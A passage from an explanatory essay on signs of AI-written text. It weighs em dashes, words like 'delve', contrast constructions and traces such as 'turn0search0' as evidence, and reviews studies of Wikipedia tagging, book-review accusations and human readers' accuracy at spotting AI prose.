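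Czuma attributes the delay to researchers' caution and to improvements in the models. Another possible reason is that early ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, used few dashes, as Goedecke observed. Researchers could therefore have relied on it heavily throughout 2023 without leaving any in their papers. The share was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026, so the rise may have levelled off.

Czuma ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where AI should not have caused one. First, he split the papers from before ChatGPT at 30 June 2021 and found a change of only 0.13 percentage points, small enough to be chance, so dashes were not already becoming fashionable. He then looked at sections that authors have little reason to polish. Dashes stayed almost non-existent in data availability statements and rose from 0.22% to 0.46% in acknowledgements. Czuma treats this rise as negligible. It is small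 in percentage points, but the share doubled, and a software change that multiplied dashes everywhere would also produce a small rise where there were few to begin with. The acknowledgements are therefore weaker evidence than the 2021 test. Dashes also increased more in the Discussion than in the Results, which is better evidence because one would expect it if authors used AI mainly for the sections with the most prose.

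### Press releases from Congress

A companion study, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (2026), covers 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Czuma counted only dashes without spaces around them, because a release usually opens with a place name and a spaced dash. The share of releases with such a dash was 12.9% in 2021 and 14.7% in 2024, then rose to 24.8% in 2025. Hyphens did not become rarer, so software was probably not just converting them into dashes. The rate also nearly doubled in the 224 offices that issued releases every year.

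This evidence is weaker than the medical study's. Czuma had planned to go ahead only if his software left an opening dash behind in no more than 2% of releases, but the true figure was about 5%. Most of the remaining dashes had spaces, so they did not enter the main count, and ignoring the first 120 characters of every release barely changed the result. Still, he accepts that the study did not meet this condition and calls its interpretation exploratory. The size of the rise also depends on how the years are combined. Pooling all the text from 2023 to 2025 gives a rate 1.55 times the earlier one, just above the threshold of 1.5 he had set for a meaningful change, while averaging the three years equally gives 1.43.

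The increase may also reflect the habits of new staff, since a new Congress and a new administration took office in January 2025. Czuma found similar increases in Democratic and Republican offices, so a change of party control alone does not explain it. He cannot rule out staff turnover, though, or tell whether a new press secretary liked em dashes or used ChatGPT.

### What a dash says about one paper

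In 2025, 2,872 of the 14,145 medical preprints had an em dash in the Discussion. If people still used em dashes as often as they did before ChatGPT, about 598 of the preprints (4.23%) would have had one without AI. That is about 21% of the preprints with an em dash. The same calculation gives about half for the 2025 press releases, because congressional staff used more em dashes before ChatGPT.

People may well be using more em dashes than they used to, though. Czuma used software to find papers whose authors said whether AI had helped with the writing. In 2025 he found 57 whose authors explicitly denied it, and 14 of those (24.6%) had an em dash. At the old rate, only two or three would have. Some authors may have made false statements, or the software may have misread them. But people who read AI prose all day may also be picking up its punctuation, in which case more than one em dash in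 five was written without AI.

Among preprints that declared AI help in 2025, 32.1% had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of those that did not. That gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, but the second group must include many people who used AI without mentioning it. Comparing the first group with papers from before ChatGPT gives 7.6. The true ratio probably lies between these two figures. It is higher than the 1.24 for GPT-4.1 in the essay example because medical researchers used to avoid em dashes, while essayists have always liked them.

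Even at 7.6, a dash would be evidence that a model had some part in the paper, not that the author had done anything wrong. The model may only have corrected the English of a doctor who did all the research. Czuma, for example, discloses in his own study of Congress that an AI assistant helped with the code and edited the language.

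## The word "delve" and the vocabulary of chatbots

After ChatGPT's release, medical preprints used more em dashes and more of the words that LLMs overuse. Czuma searched their abstracts for eight of these words. The odds of finding this vocabulary roughly quadrupled, while the odds of finding an em dash roughly tripled. The best-known chatbot word is "delve", which caused a public quarrel in April 2024 after the investor Paul Graham received an email containing it.

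### Paul Graham's email

Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on X that someone had sent him a cold email proposing a project. "Then I noticed it used the word 'delve,'" he added. He later explained that, although he disliked the word, his point was that it was "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". According to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, his first post got more than 10 million views.

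Many of the people who objected were Nigerian. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (ayjay, 2025) quotes an essay's explanation that Nigerian English ordinarily uses a more heightened register and that "delve" is not unusual in it. Pulse Nigeria reports that critics called Graham naive about how people write English as a second language. It also says he insisted that ChatGPT had certainly written any text containing the word. The posts it quotes don't go that far, though he mentioned no other evidence in them.

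The critics were in effect disputing the likelihood ratio. "Delve" might be rare in most of Graham's email but ordinary in a formal pitch from Lagos, where it would be much weaker evidence of AI writing.

By May 2026 Graham was relying on a different sign. The Decoder's *Y Combinator founder Paul Graham says AI-written founder emails feel like being* reports that he complained of more and more founders writing to him in a "hard-hitting journalistic style". He says he has never finished an email that had a person's name on it but was clearly AI-generated. Someone who stops reading once he decides an email is AI-generated is unlikely to learn when he has misjudged a writer.

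### How good a sign "delve" was

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for words that GPT-3.5 overused and that had become more common in PubMed's biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They excluded words like "omicron", whose rise had an obvious cause. To identify overuse, they had GPT-3.5 write new versions of 10,000 abstracts from summaries. They found 21 words that met both criteria, including "showcasing", "intricate" and "realm". "Delves" had the steepest rise, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

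Adding up their figures for "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" gives these rates:

| Text | Uses per million words |
|---|---|
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 218 |
| Abstracts by GPT-4o mini | 42 |
| Preprints in physics, computing and related fields (abstracts) | 8.3 |
| News and transcripts | 4.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.7 |
| PubMed abstracts | 1.7 |

GPT-3.5 used "delve" about 127 times as often as PubMed's authors did. If it had written one abstract in ten, finding the word in an abstract would raise the probability of AI authorship from 10% to 93%. GPT-4o mini used it only 5 times as often as the physics and computing preprints did, so under the same assumption, finding it would raise the probability only to 36%. Most AI text also lacks the word, since even at GPT-3.5's rate only about one 200-word abstract in 23 would contain it.

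Chatbot vocabulary varies between models. GPT-4o mini used "underscore" and its variants about 30 times as often as GPT-3.5 did. Vocabulary also varies with the type of writing. *Antislop* lists the words that 67 models overuse most, and its leading entries would suit a novel, such as "flickered", which is on the lists of 98.5% of the models, and "muttered", which is on those of 82.1%. A reader who learned to spot AI from scientific abstracts would miss these words.

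### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, is the most influential estimate of how far LLMs have spread through scientific writing. It adapts a method from studies of the Covid pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The paper makes the same comparison for word frequencies in 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, so it needs no AI-written samples.

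For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, then extended the trend to 2024:

expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

For words that had been getting rarer, they used the 2022 share instead, which made the estimate of excess use more conservative. They left out 2023 because LLMs might already have affected it.

They then compared the observed share with the expected one. The ratio between the two highlights rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. The difference highlights common words, led by "potential" (5.2 percentage points above expected), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7).

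The gap for "potential" means that 52 more abstracts in every 1,000 contained the word than expected. If people's own use of the word followed the earlier trend, LLMs must have helped write or edit at least 5.2% of all abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some of the abstracts it edits would have contained the word anyway.

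Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "within" and "particularly", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, which implies at least 200,000 papers a year.

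Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, but the pattern in 2024 was unusual. The excess words during the pandemic were nearly all related to subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while those in 2024 were nearly all stylistic, and two thirds of these style words were verbs. The method cannot distinguish words supplied by a model from words a person picked up from AI prose, although Kobak and colleagues expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower.

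In August 2026 Holzwarth and colleagues, who include Kobak, published the tighter bound behind the 25% minimum for "these":

share of LLM-assisted texts ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The division corrects for LLM-assisted abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. With this formula and a better choice of words, the estimate for 2024 rose to 31% of abstracts in a collection of open-access papers, and the estimate for 2025 was 53%. The extrapolation gets less reliable each year because some people now imitate chatbot vocabulary and others avoid it.

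### Why chatbots favour these words

One theory is that chatbots overuse words like "delve" because of the regional English of the people who rate models' answers. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarises this argument, which comes from the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies often outsource this rating to countries such as Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. If the raters prefer answers that resemble their own formal English, a model used worldwide could pick up their vocabulary during post-training.

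Juzek and Ward checked a collection of texts in varieties of English from around the world and found none in which their 21 words were especially common. But the samples for most varieties had only about a million words. At the rate found in news writing, a sample that size would contain four or five uses of "delve" in any form, so it would be hard to tell whether a country that appeared to use the word twice as often really did or whether the difference was chance. The check is evidence against a very large regional difference, but it can't rule out a modest one.

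They also doubt that GPT-3.5 simply copied its training data, because it used these words far more often than any of the human collections they examined. But OpenAI has not published the training data.

To test whether the models' architecture was responsible, Juzek and Ward compared the base version of Llama 2 with its post-trained chat version. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a model predicts the next words more easily. The base version scored almost the same on human abstracts (1.62) and GPT-3.5's rewrites (1.63). The chat version scored 1.05 on the human abstracts and 0.89 on the rewrites. Both versions have the same architecture, so post-training is the more likely cause. But the rewrites differed from the originals in many ways, so the 21 words may not explain the gap.

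Their first experiment with raters was inconclusive. They showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one without, and the raters showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, the raters preferred the other abstract, perhaps because they already knew the word's reputation. The researchers had also forced GPT-3.5 to include the words, which made some abstracts worse.

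In a 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward found a 52.4% preference for overused words. They had recruited 90% of their participants from Africa and removed all texts containing "delve" or other notorious AI words. The result therefore doesn't show that raters liked "delve", and it can't show that their regional English mattered because there was no comparison group from elsewhere.

### Whom a word list puts at risk

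Like "these", the common words behind the 13.5% estimate, such as "across" and "within", can reveal LLM use in a large set of abstracts but aren't evidence against an individual scientist. "Delves" is much better evidence when it appears. It occurred at 28 times the expected rate in 2024, so about 96% of that year's abstracts containing it were more than the earlier trend predicted. But at 14 uses per million words, only about one 250-word abstract in 280 would contain it, so searching for it would miss nearly all LLM-assisted abstracts.

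The remaining 4% are real people. Some authors used "delve" before ChatGPT existed, and presumably many still do. The 96% is an average for biomedical authors, so we can infer little from it about a Nigerian entrepreneur's email.

A word list may also catch some AI users and miss others. Kobak and colleagues' lower bound for LLM use was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. They suggest that native speakers may use LLMs just as much but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. If so, a reader who relies on the list is more likely to accuse second-language writers than native speakers who used LLMs in the same way.

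Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023, the marker words were much less common in medical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in those from countries where most people are. By 2025 the rates were nearly the same. These results do not suggest that the words come naturally to second-language writers in general, though the averages could hide differences between countries, including the Nigerian usage that Graham's critics described. Second-language writers who openly use a model for help with English are also at risk, and some detectors increase that risk.

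Broader word lists falsely flag more human writers. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked since the release* tracks 27 terms, including "key", "essential" and "significant", in 490,000 web pages. Their combined rate rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 26.0 in January 2026. Even at the January 2023 rate, about 45% of 500-word pages would have contained at least one of the terms if they occurred independently.

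### "Not X but Y"

Readers also suspect sentences that reject one idea in order to assert another. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues measured several versions of this pattern for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). They compared 4,744 computational linguistics papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026:

| Pattern | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 |
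|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| "not only X but Y" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 |

The software often misclassified other sentences as "X, not Y", especially in the older papers. Allowing for its error rates, that pattern became about ten times as common, compared with seven times for "rather than" and less than twice for the famous "not X but Y".

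Zamaraeva and colleagues also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" in all 200 papers based on work from 2019, but only 60 of the originals contained it, a likelihood ratio of 3.3. Of 200 originals from 2026, 187 contained it, so the ratio falls to 1.07. Some of the 2026 originals were probably LLM-assisted, but a reader today would learn almost nothing from a single "rather than".

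Post-training may again be the cause. In the collections of rated answers that developers use for post-training, raters tended to favour answers with the construction. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that one such contrast looks careful in a short answer, and that raters never see how tiresome dozens become in a long paper. But when the researchers tested an open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of post-training, its use of "rather than" did not increase.

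A pattern that is more common in AI writing in one genre can be more common in human writing in another. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) compared three Claude models with human writers, counting "not X but Y" and similar patterns per 10,000 words. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less than people did, 1.3 times against 8.2. The rates in argumentative essays were 22.0 for the models and 17.2 for people, a difference that could easily be chance. The samples were small, the human speeches were by figures such as Lincoln, and neither of the larger differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing several genres.

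Boggia suggests that three or more of these patterns in a short passage strongly indicate AI, but his own figures don't support that for essays. If the patterns occurred independently, three or more would appear in about 10% of the models' 500-word passages and 6% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. For speeches, the ratio would be about 6.

Whether the contrast is needed may be a better clue than how often it appears. *Not X, but When* (2026) classifies 52.8% of models' uses of the Mandarin equivalent as optional, meaning nothing in the context called for rejecting the alternative. The figure for people was 33.3%, but it comes from only 33 examples.

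### Groups of three

Bakhshi's *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counts groups of three parallel items in 75 argumentative texts from each of three sources. Texts by four LLMs averaged 7.13 groups, compared with 3.73 in essays by human experts and 4.87 in essays by non-experts. The AI texts were slightly longer, which accounts for a little of the difference.

The counts varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 3.5. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen expert's essay would contain more groups of three than a randomly chosen AI text about one time in four, and a non-expert's essay would about one time in three. An LLM did the counting, and Bakhshi did not systematically check its labels against human judgments.

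## How Wikipedia editors, students and book reviewers identify AI writing

Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* lists most of the tells described so far, along with dozens of others. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers, compiled the list to help editors find undisclosed AI text, and most of its examples come from real articles, drafts and discussions. The group has tracked AI-generated text on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has prohibited editors from using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, although they may still use them to copyedit their own prose or translate from another language's Wikipedia.

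### Signs of style

Many of the signs concern how a text treats its subject. One article described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Other articles end with a section on "challenges" and a vaguely hopeful last sentence, or attach a comment to a plain fact with a verb such as "highlighting" or "reflecting". According to the editors, LLMs tend to produce statistically likely statements, so they replace unusual facts with praise that would suit many subjects. For example, "the inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

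The list also covers words, sentence patterns and punctuation. It sorts the vocabulary by period, since "delve" was typical of 2023 and early 2024, while "showcasing" and "highlighting" are still common in text from newer models. For editors with time for only a few entries, Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* recommends several, including those on exaggerated significance, superficial analysis and vocabulary, but not the one on em dashes. An earlier version of the list, quoted by FlowingData, included the reassurance that "No one is taking your em-dashes away".

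The editors also list popular signs of AI writing that don't work. Perfect grammar may just mean the writer is good at grammar. A mixture of casual and formal language may come from someone young, neurodivergent or used to technical writing. Missing citations don't help either, because more than 570,000 Wikipedia articles are tagged as needing them and most are older than LLMs. The editors warn that false accusations can drive newcomers away.

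Unlike most places where people look for AI writing, Wikipedia saves every version of an article, so an editor can find out when someone added a passage. If that was before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the editor can safely rule out AI. The cleanup guide tells editors to check the date every time, because searches for the listed signs turn up older text "startlingly often". Without that check, each of those passages would have been a false positive. People presumably still write like that, but the date can't rule out AI in anything they have added since the release.

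Both guides cite research in which heavy users of LLMs judged articles correctly about 90% of the time, and conclude that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one false accusation. That is right only if about half the pages the expert checks are AI-written. If only 100 pages in 1,000 were AI-written, and the expert were 90% accurate on both kinds, the expert would correctly tag 90 AI-written pages and wrongly tag 90 of the 900 human-written ones, so half the accusations would be false.

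### Traces of how a text was made

Chatbot use can also leave traces that have little to do with style. Some people paste in chatbot messages intended for the user. One addition to Wikipedia began "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022", and one request to its editors ended with the signature "[Your Name] and Chloe".

Chatbots also leave technical traces. They usually format text in markdown, but Wikipedia uses its own notation, wikitext, which chatbots often get wrong. When people copy an answer from ChatGPT, its links to sources may turn into codes such as "turn0search0", which editors first noticed in February 2025.

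Chatbots also invent references. In one of the list's examples, ChatGPT cited a 1967 article by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than 30 years earlier. The identification number it gave for the article belonged to a different paper.

These traces are much stronger evidence than style because people rarely produce them without a chatbot. Hardly anyone would type "turn0search0" without copying it, whereas many people write "pivotal". If the code appeared in one AI text in 100 and one human text in 100,000, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000, and finding the code would raise the probability of AI use from 10% to 99%. Two editors are also more likely to agree when they look up a reference than when they judge whether a sentence sounds artificial.

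Some traces have innocent explanations. Programmers and Reddit users often write in markdown, so markdown alone is weak evidence. Between 2018 and 2023, a flaw in Wikipedia's editing software led many editors to cite unrelated medical papers by accident. In 2020, for example, a list of Disney television films cited an article about rat livers. A tracking code that names ChatGPT in a link all but proves that someone used it, but they may have used it only to find a source for a sentence they wrote themselves. The editors recommend asking the person who added a wrong link about it, because someone who can supply the correct one and explain the mistake has probably made an ordinary human error.

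Wikipedia has a rule for clear cases that lets editors have an unreviewed AI-generated page deleted quickly, but only if it shows the most objective signs of AI writing. Stylistic signs alone are not enough.

However, most AI text contains no such trace. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a check of articles that the detector Pangram had flagged. Only 7% cited sources that did not exist, but more than two thirds cited a real and relevant source for information that it did not contain. An editor has to read the source to discover this. It is also better evidence of an unreliable article than of AI, because people misreport sources too. Anyone can also delete a stray code or a chatbot's greeting. The Wikipedia editors caution against merely tidying up such signs, since that leaves the false claims in place and makes them harder to find.

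### The reasons editors give

Wikipedia editors who suspect that an article contains AI writing can add a tag, which displays a warning banner, and may state a reason. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected all 11,882 tags from October 2024 to September 2026. About half (6,046) came with a reason, and nearly all of those were from December 2025 onwards. Three of the 797 editors who used the tag placed about 70% of the tags, so the results largely reflect the habits of a few people.

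The researchers sorted the reasons into five kinds of evidence. These are some of the most common examples of each, and a single reason could include several:

| Kind of evidence | Examples, with their share of the 6,046 reasons |
|---|---|
| Outside resources | *Signs of AI writing* (40.4%), Wikipedia's AI noticeboard (29.8%) |
| "Vibes" | "etc" (34.0%), resemblance to LLMs of a particular year (16.4%) |
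| Features of the text | Typical LLM vocabulary (24.3%), promotional tone (13.2%), markdown (5.1%) |
| The author | The same user's pattern of AI use (21.7%), rapid edits (2.5%) |
| Content | Superficial analysis (16.0%), undue emphasis on significance (8.6%) |

Editors rarely named dashes in their reasons. The three labels for dashes are not among the 25 most common, so dashes appeared in at most about 4% of reasons. Labels for invented references are also not among the 25, but the researchers split these references among many labels, so their combined share may be larger. Editors may also have had some of the clearest cases deleted instead of tagging them.

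More than a fifth of the reasons mentioned other AI use by the same person. This is useful evidence if that use is well established, because it makes it more likely that their other work used AI too. But if the first judgment was wrong, it can lead people to misjudge everything else that person has written.

The reasons also became shorter. In January and February 2026, 63% to 78% of tags came with at least four words of explanation. By August and September, 20% to 26% did, and 30% to 45% had only a link. From July, most of the links to outside resources led to the AI noticeboard, where editors coordinate clean-up. The share of reasons that mentioned any feature of the text fell from about 80% in December to under 20% in September.

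An accused writer can at least use a link to the list to learn what kinds of feature to look for, but a link to the noticeboard mainly shows that other editors already suspect the article. The three most prolific editors started this practice, and others took it up about two months later.

Tags that cite the same sign are not independent confirmation that it works. At least 66 editors both placed tags and helped to write *Signs of AI writing*, adding examples from articles they had flagged. Other editors then cite the list when they tag more articles. It also seems to narrow what they write. Morgenstern and colleagues measured this with Heaps' law, which relates the number of distinct words in a text (V) to its total number of words (N):

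V = K × N^β

K and β are constants fitted to the text, and a lower β means that new words appear more slowly. The fitted β was 0.60 for reasons that did not cite the list and 0.44 for those that did, so doubling the text would increase the number of distinct words by 52% in the first group and 36% in the second.

### Too neutral or too enthusiastic

Morgenstern and colleagues also analysed 74 surveys of high school students and undergraduates in Vermont. Some students answered both before and after a workshop, so the surveys may have come from as few as 44 people. More than 90% of respondents believed they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they disagreed about the signs. Some looked for "flowery" language and others for "plain" language, and they were also divided over whether mistakes or a lack of mistakes suggested AI. One student described AI writing as having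 "extremely formal" grammar and also "errors in grammar".

The students agreed more about neutrality, describing AI writing as "super neutral" and unemotional. One mentioned its "refusal to commit to an opinion". Wikipedia's editors instead tagged articles for a "promotional tone" or for being "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to "pragmatic infelicity", meaning language that does not fit its setting. Friends expect each other to have opinions and feelings, so a carefully balanced message seems artificial. Enthusiasm stands out in an encyclopedia, which is supposed to be neutral. The students' wording supports this argument. They often objected that a text was "too" detailed or "overly" friendly, and one found dashes "kinda out of place for a conversation that seems more informal".

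If that is right, people who don't know or who ignore the conventions of a setting are especially at risk of being falsely accused. Wikipedia editors may mistake a newcomer who writes lovingly about her home town for a chatbot, and friends may make the same mistake about someone who texts them in complete, formal sentences.

But the two groups may have seen different kinds of AI writing. A chatbot may well give a balanced answer to a personal question and produce something like a travel brochure when asked for an article about a town, so both descriptions could be accurate. The researchers did not know which texts AI had written, so the study can't show whether both descriptions are accurate or how many of the 11,882 tags were correct.

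An accusation of AI use can also be a way to win an argument. In one survey question, one person says that "ghosting", or cutting off contact without explanation, is never acceptable. Another replies that it can sometimes be the safer choice, and is told "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the dashes in the reply had prompted the remark. Others thought the remark was meant to dismiss the reply, and one wrote that it "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

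### Accusations in book reviews

Amazon customers can say that AI wrote a book without having to justify the claim to editors. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews from a sample of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. An LLM scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) reached the threshold. Two of these did not mention AI at all. One, from 2018, suggested that the author had not personally written the book, which at the time would have meant a human ghostwriter.

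The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and 0.8% for American history. But the 35.1% comes from 13 of 37 reviews, and those 13 covered only three books. Dibia also collected the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and deliberately included many with one star. His figures therefore describe the most prominent criticism, and the rate among all readers could be quite different.

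Most of the accusations had little behind them. This was the main evidence in the 36 reviews that did allege AI authorship:

| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| None | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Some reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean that a book is bad. One applied it to most of a book published in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Another complained that the explanations in a book from 2019 "read like copied from ChatGPT", though that may only have been a comparison. A third suggested that a guide to computer security was the work of AI, a careless editor or a non-native English speaker. All six accusations in the computer security category concerned guides to the same company's certification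 exams. Such guides follow a published list of exam objectives, so they are likely to sound formulaic whoever writes them.

Other reviewers gave evidence that someone could check. One said that the author of a herbal guide did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. Another noticed leaves growing out of a character's head in a colouring book. Two or more reviewers made accusations against each of eight books, and for four of those books they also cited evidence of this kind. Dibia considers such cases stronger than isolated complaints.

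An untraceable author, AI-generated pictures and several reviewers with the same suspicion are stronger evidence of AI writing than style, but still not conclusive. The author may be using a pen name, and an AI-generated picture does not show that AI wrote the text beside it. Reviewers can also read earlier reviews before posting their own, so they may not have reached the same suspicion independently.

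A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% alleged AI authorship when the book was in one of the three AI-related categories, compared with 4.4% for non-technical books. Reading about chatbots may make people more likely to suspect AI. Books about AI may also be more likely to contain AI writing, and self-published books, which are common in the generative AI category, attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers. Dibia did not know which books AI had helped to write, so he could not separate these explanations or tell how many of the accusations were right. Any accusation that ChatGPT wrote a book from 2018 was certainly wrong, because ChatGPT did not exist then.

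## Experiments on whether readers can recognise AI text

Researchers who run an experiment, unlike Dibia, know who wrote each text, so they can count readers' mistakes. Readers' accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to nearly perfect.

### Early experiments

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 online workers to read five short stories, news articles or recipes each and judge whether a human or an AI wrote each one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when human texts were mixed with texts by GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when they were mixed with texts by the newer GPT-3.

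Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 other people one of three kinds of brief training. Some read advice on what to look for, some judged three practice texts and then read explanations of the answers, and some compared human and machine texts side by side. The practice texts worked best, but accuracy reached only about 55%. Like the Vermont students, these readers often gave contradictory reasons. They cited formality, clarity and spelling mistakes as signs of both human and machine writing.

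*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants, using profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and people on a dating site. The researchers generated the AI profiles with versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that they had trained on real ones. In the three main experiments, readers correctly judged whether a profile was written by a person or an AI 50% to 52% of the time. Bonuses for high scores and feedback on each answer made no difference to their accuracy.

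Readers agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some ideas about AI writing. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspicious with those that AI profiles really had:

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that a reader suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
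| Nonsense | +10.5% | +23% |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Rare pairs of words | +4% | −33% |

Readers correctly treated repetition and nonsense as signs of AI text. Some also took grammatical errors as a sign, but people made more of them than the models did. Readers mistook rare word pairs for a sign of AI too, though these were more common in human text, presumably because a program that predicts likely text tends to choose common combinations. They also took profiles that mentioned family or used "I" to be human-written, but the models had learned from real profiles and did both about as often as people.

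Readers' misleading cues cancelled out their useful ones. A separate group of workers marked profiles as repetitive or nonsensical without being asked who wrote them. A rule that labelled every profile with at least one such mark as AI-written was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers who judged authorship directly. Jakesch and colleagues then used the readers' habits to select AI profiles that would seem human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

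### Practised readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got very different results in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They took 150 articles from eight American publications and had LLMs write 150 counterparts with the same titles. Freelancers read the articles in batches of 60, half of them written by humans. For each article, the freelancers judged whether a human or an AI had written it, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph explaining their verdict. The freelancers never learned which verdicts were wrong.

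Four of the first five freelancers had never used chatbots or did not use them for writing. They flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they could barely tell the two apart. The fifth edited AI text every day and made hardly any mistakes. Russell and colleagues therefore recruited ten more people who often used LLMs and had worked as editors or writers. Four of the ten passed a short test and then judged at least 90% of the first batch correctly. These four and the fifth freelancer became the study's "experts".

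The table shows how many of the AI articles in each batch they recognised, and how many of the 150 human articles they wrongly flagged:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 10 |
| Expert 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 18 |
| Expert 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 3 |
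| Expert 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 2 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0 |

The majority vote of the five experts made one mistake in 300 articles, labelling an article by o1-pro as human-written. Results from the first 60 articles overstate the experts' accuracy, because people who did badly on them were not selected as experts. The vote was still right on 239 of the other 240.

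Individually, the experts were correct about 91% of the time, close to the figure that Wikipedia's guides give for heavy users. They did worse on some batches. In the batch with Claude's articles, Expert 2 flagged nine of the 30 human articles as AI-written.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, including lists of three, in 36%. They also noticed signs that a list of words would miss, such as that every person quoted in an AI article tended to talk like the article itself. One expert spotted that the models kept reusing names, and about two thirds of the unparaphrased GPT-4o and Claude articles did contain an Emily or a Sarah. The experts associated dashes with human writers, contrary to the popular rule that dashes are a sign of AI.

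The non-experts were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and they thought people wrote more grammatically than AI. The experts knew which words chatbots overuse, but that knowledge could mislead them. When they mistook human writing for AI, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their clues, compiled these into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool readers who used the guide. Four experts still recognised at least 87% of these "humanised" articles, but Expert 3, who took contractions and slang as signs of a person, recognised none. One remaining clue was that the model gave people titles such as "Dr." more often than journalists do. Expert 1 recognised 90% of the humanised articles but also mistook seven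 of the 30 human articles for AI text, after making that mistake with three of 120 in the earlier batches. Readers who know that AI text may be disguised may become more suspicious of human writing too.

### Why the results differ

The early experiments used models without an assistant's style. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-3, then a base model, three human texts to imitate, while Jakesch and colleagues trained their models on real profiles. Anand and colleagues found that detectors also struggle with base models. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) interviewed writers who had preferred AI text from models trained further on books. When they learned that they had preferred AI text, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. However, non-experts in Russell's study did no better than chance on GPT-4o, which has an assistant's style, so the type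 of model can't fully explain why readers fail to recognise AI text.

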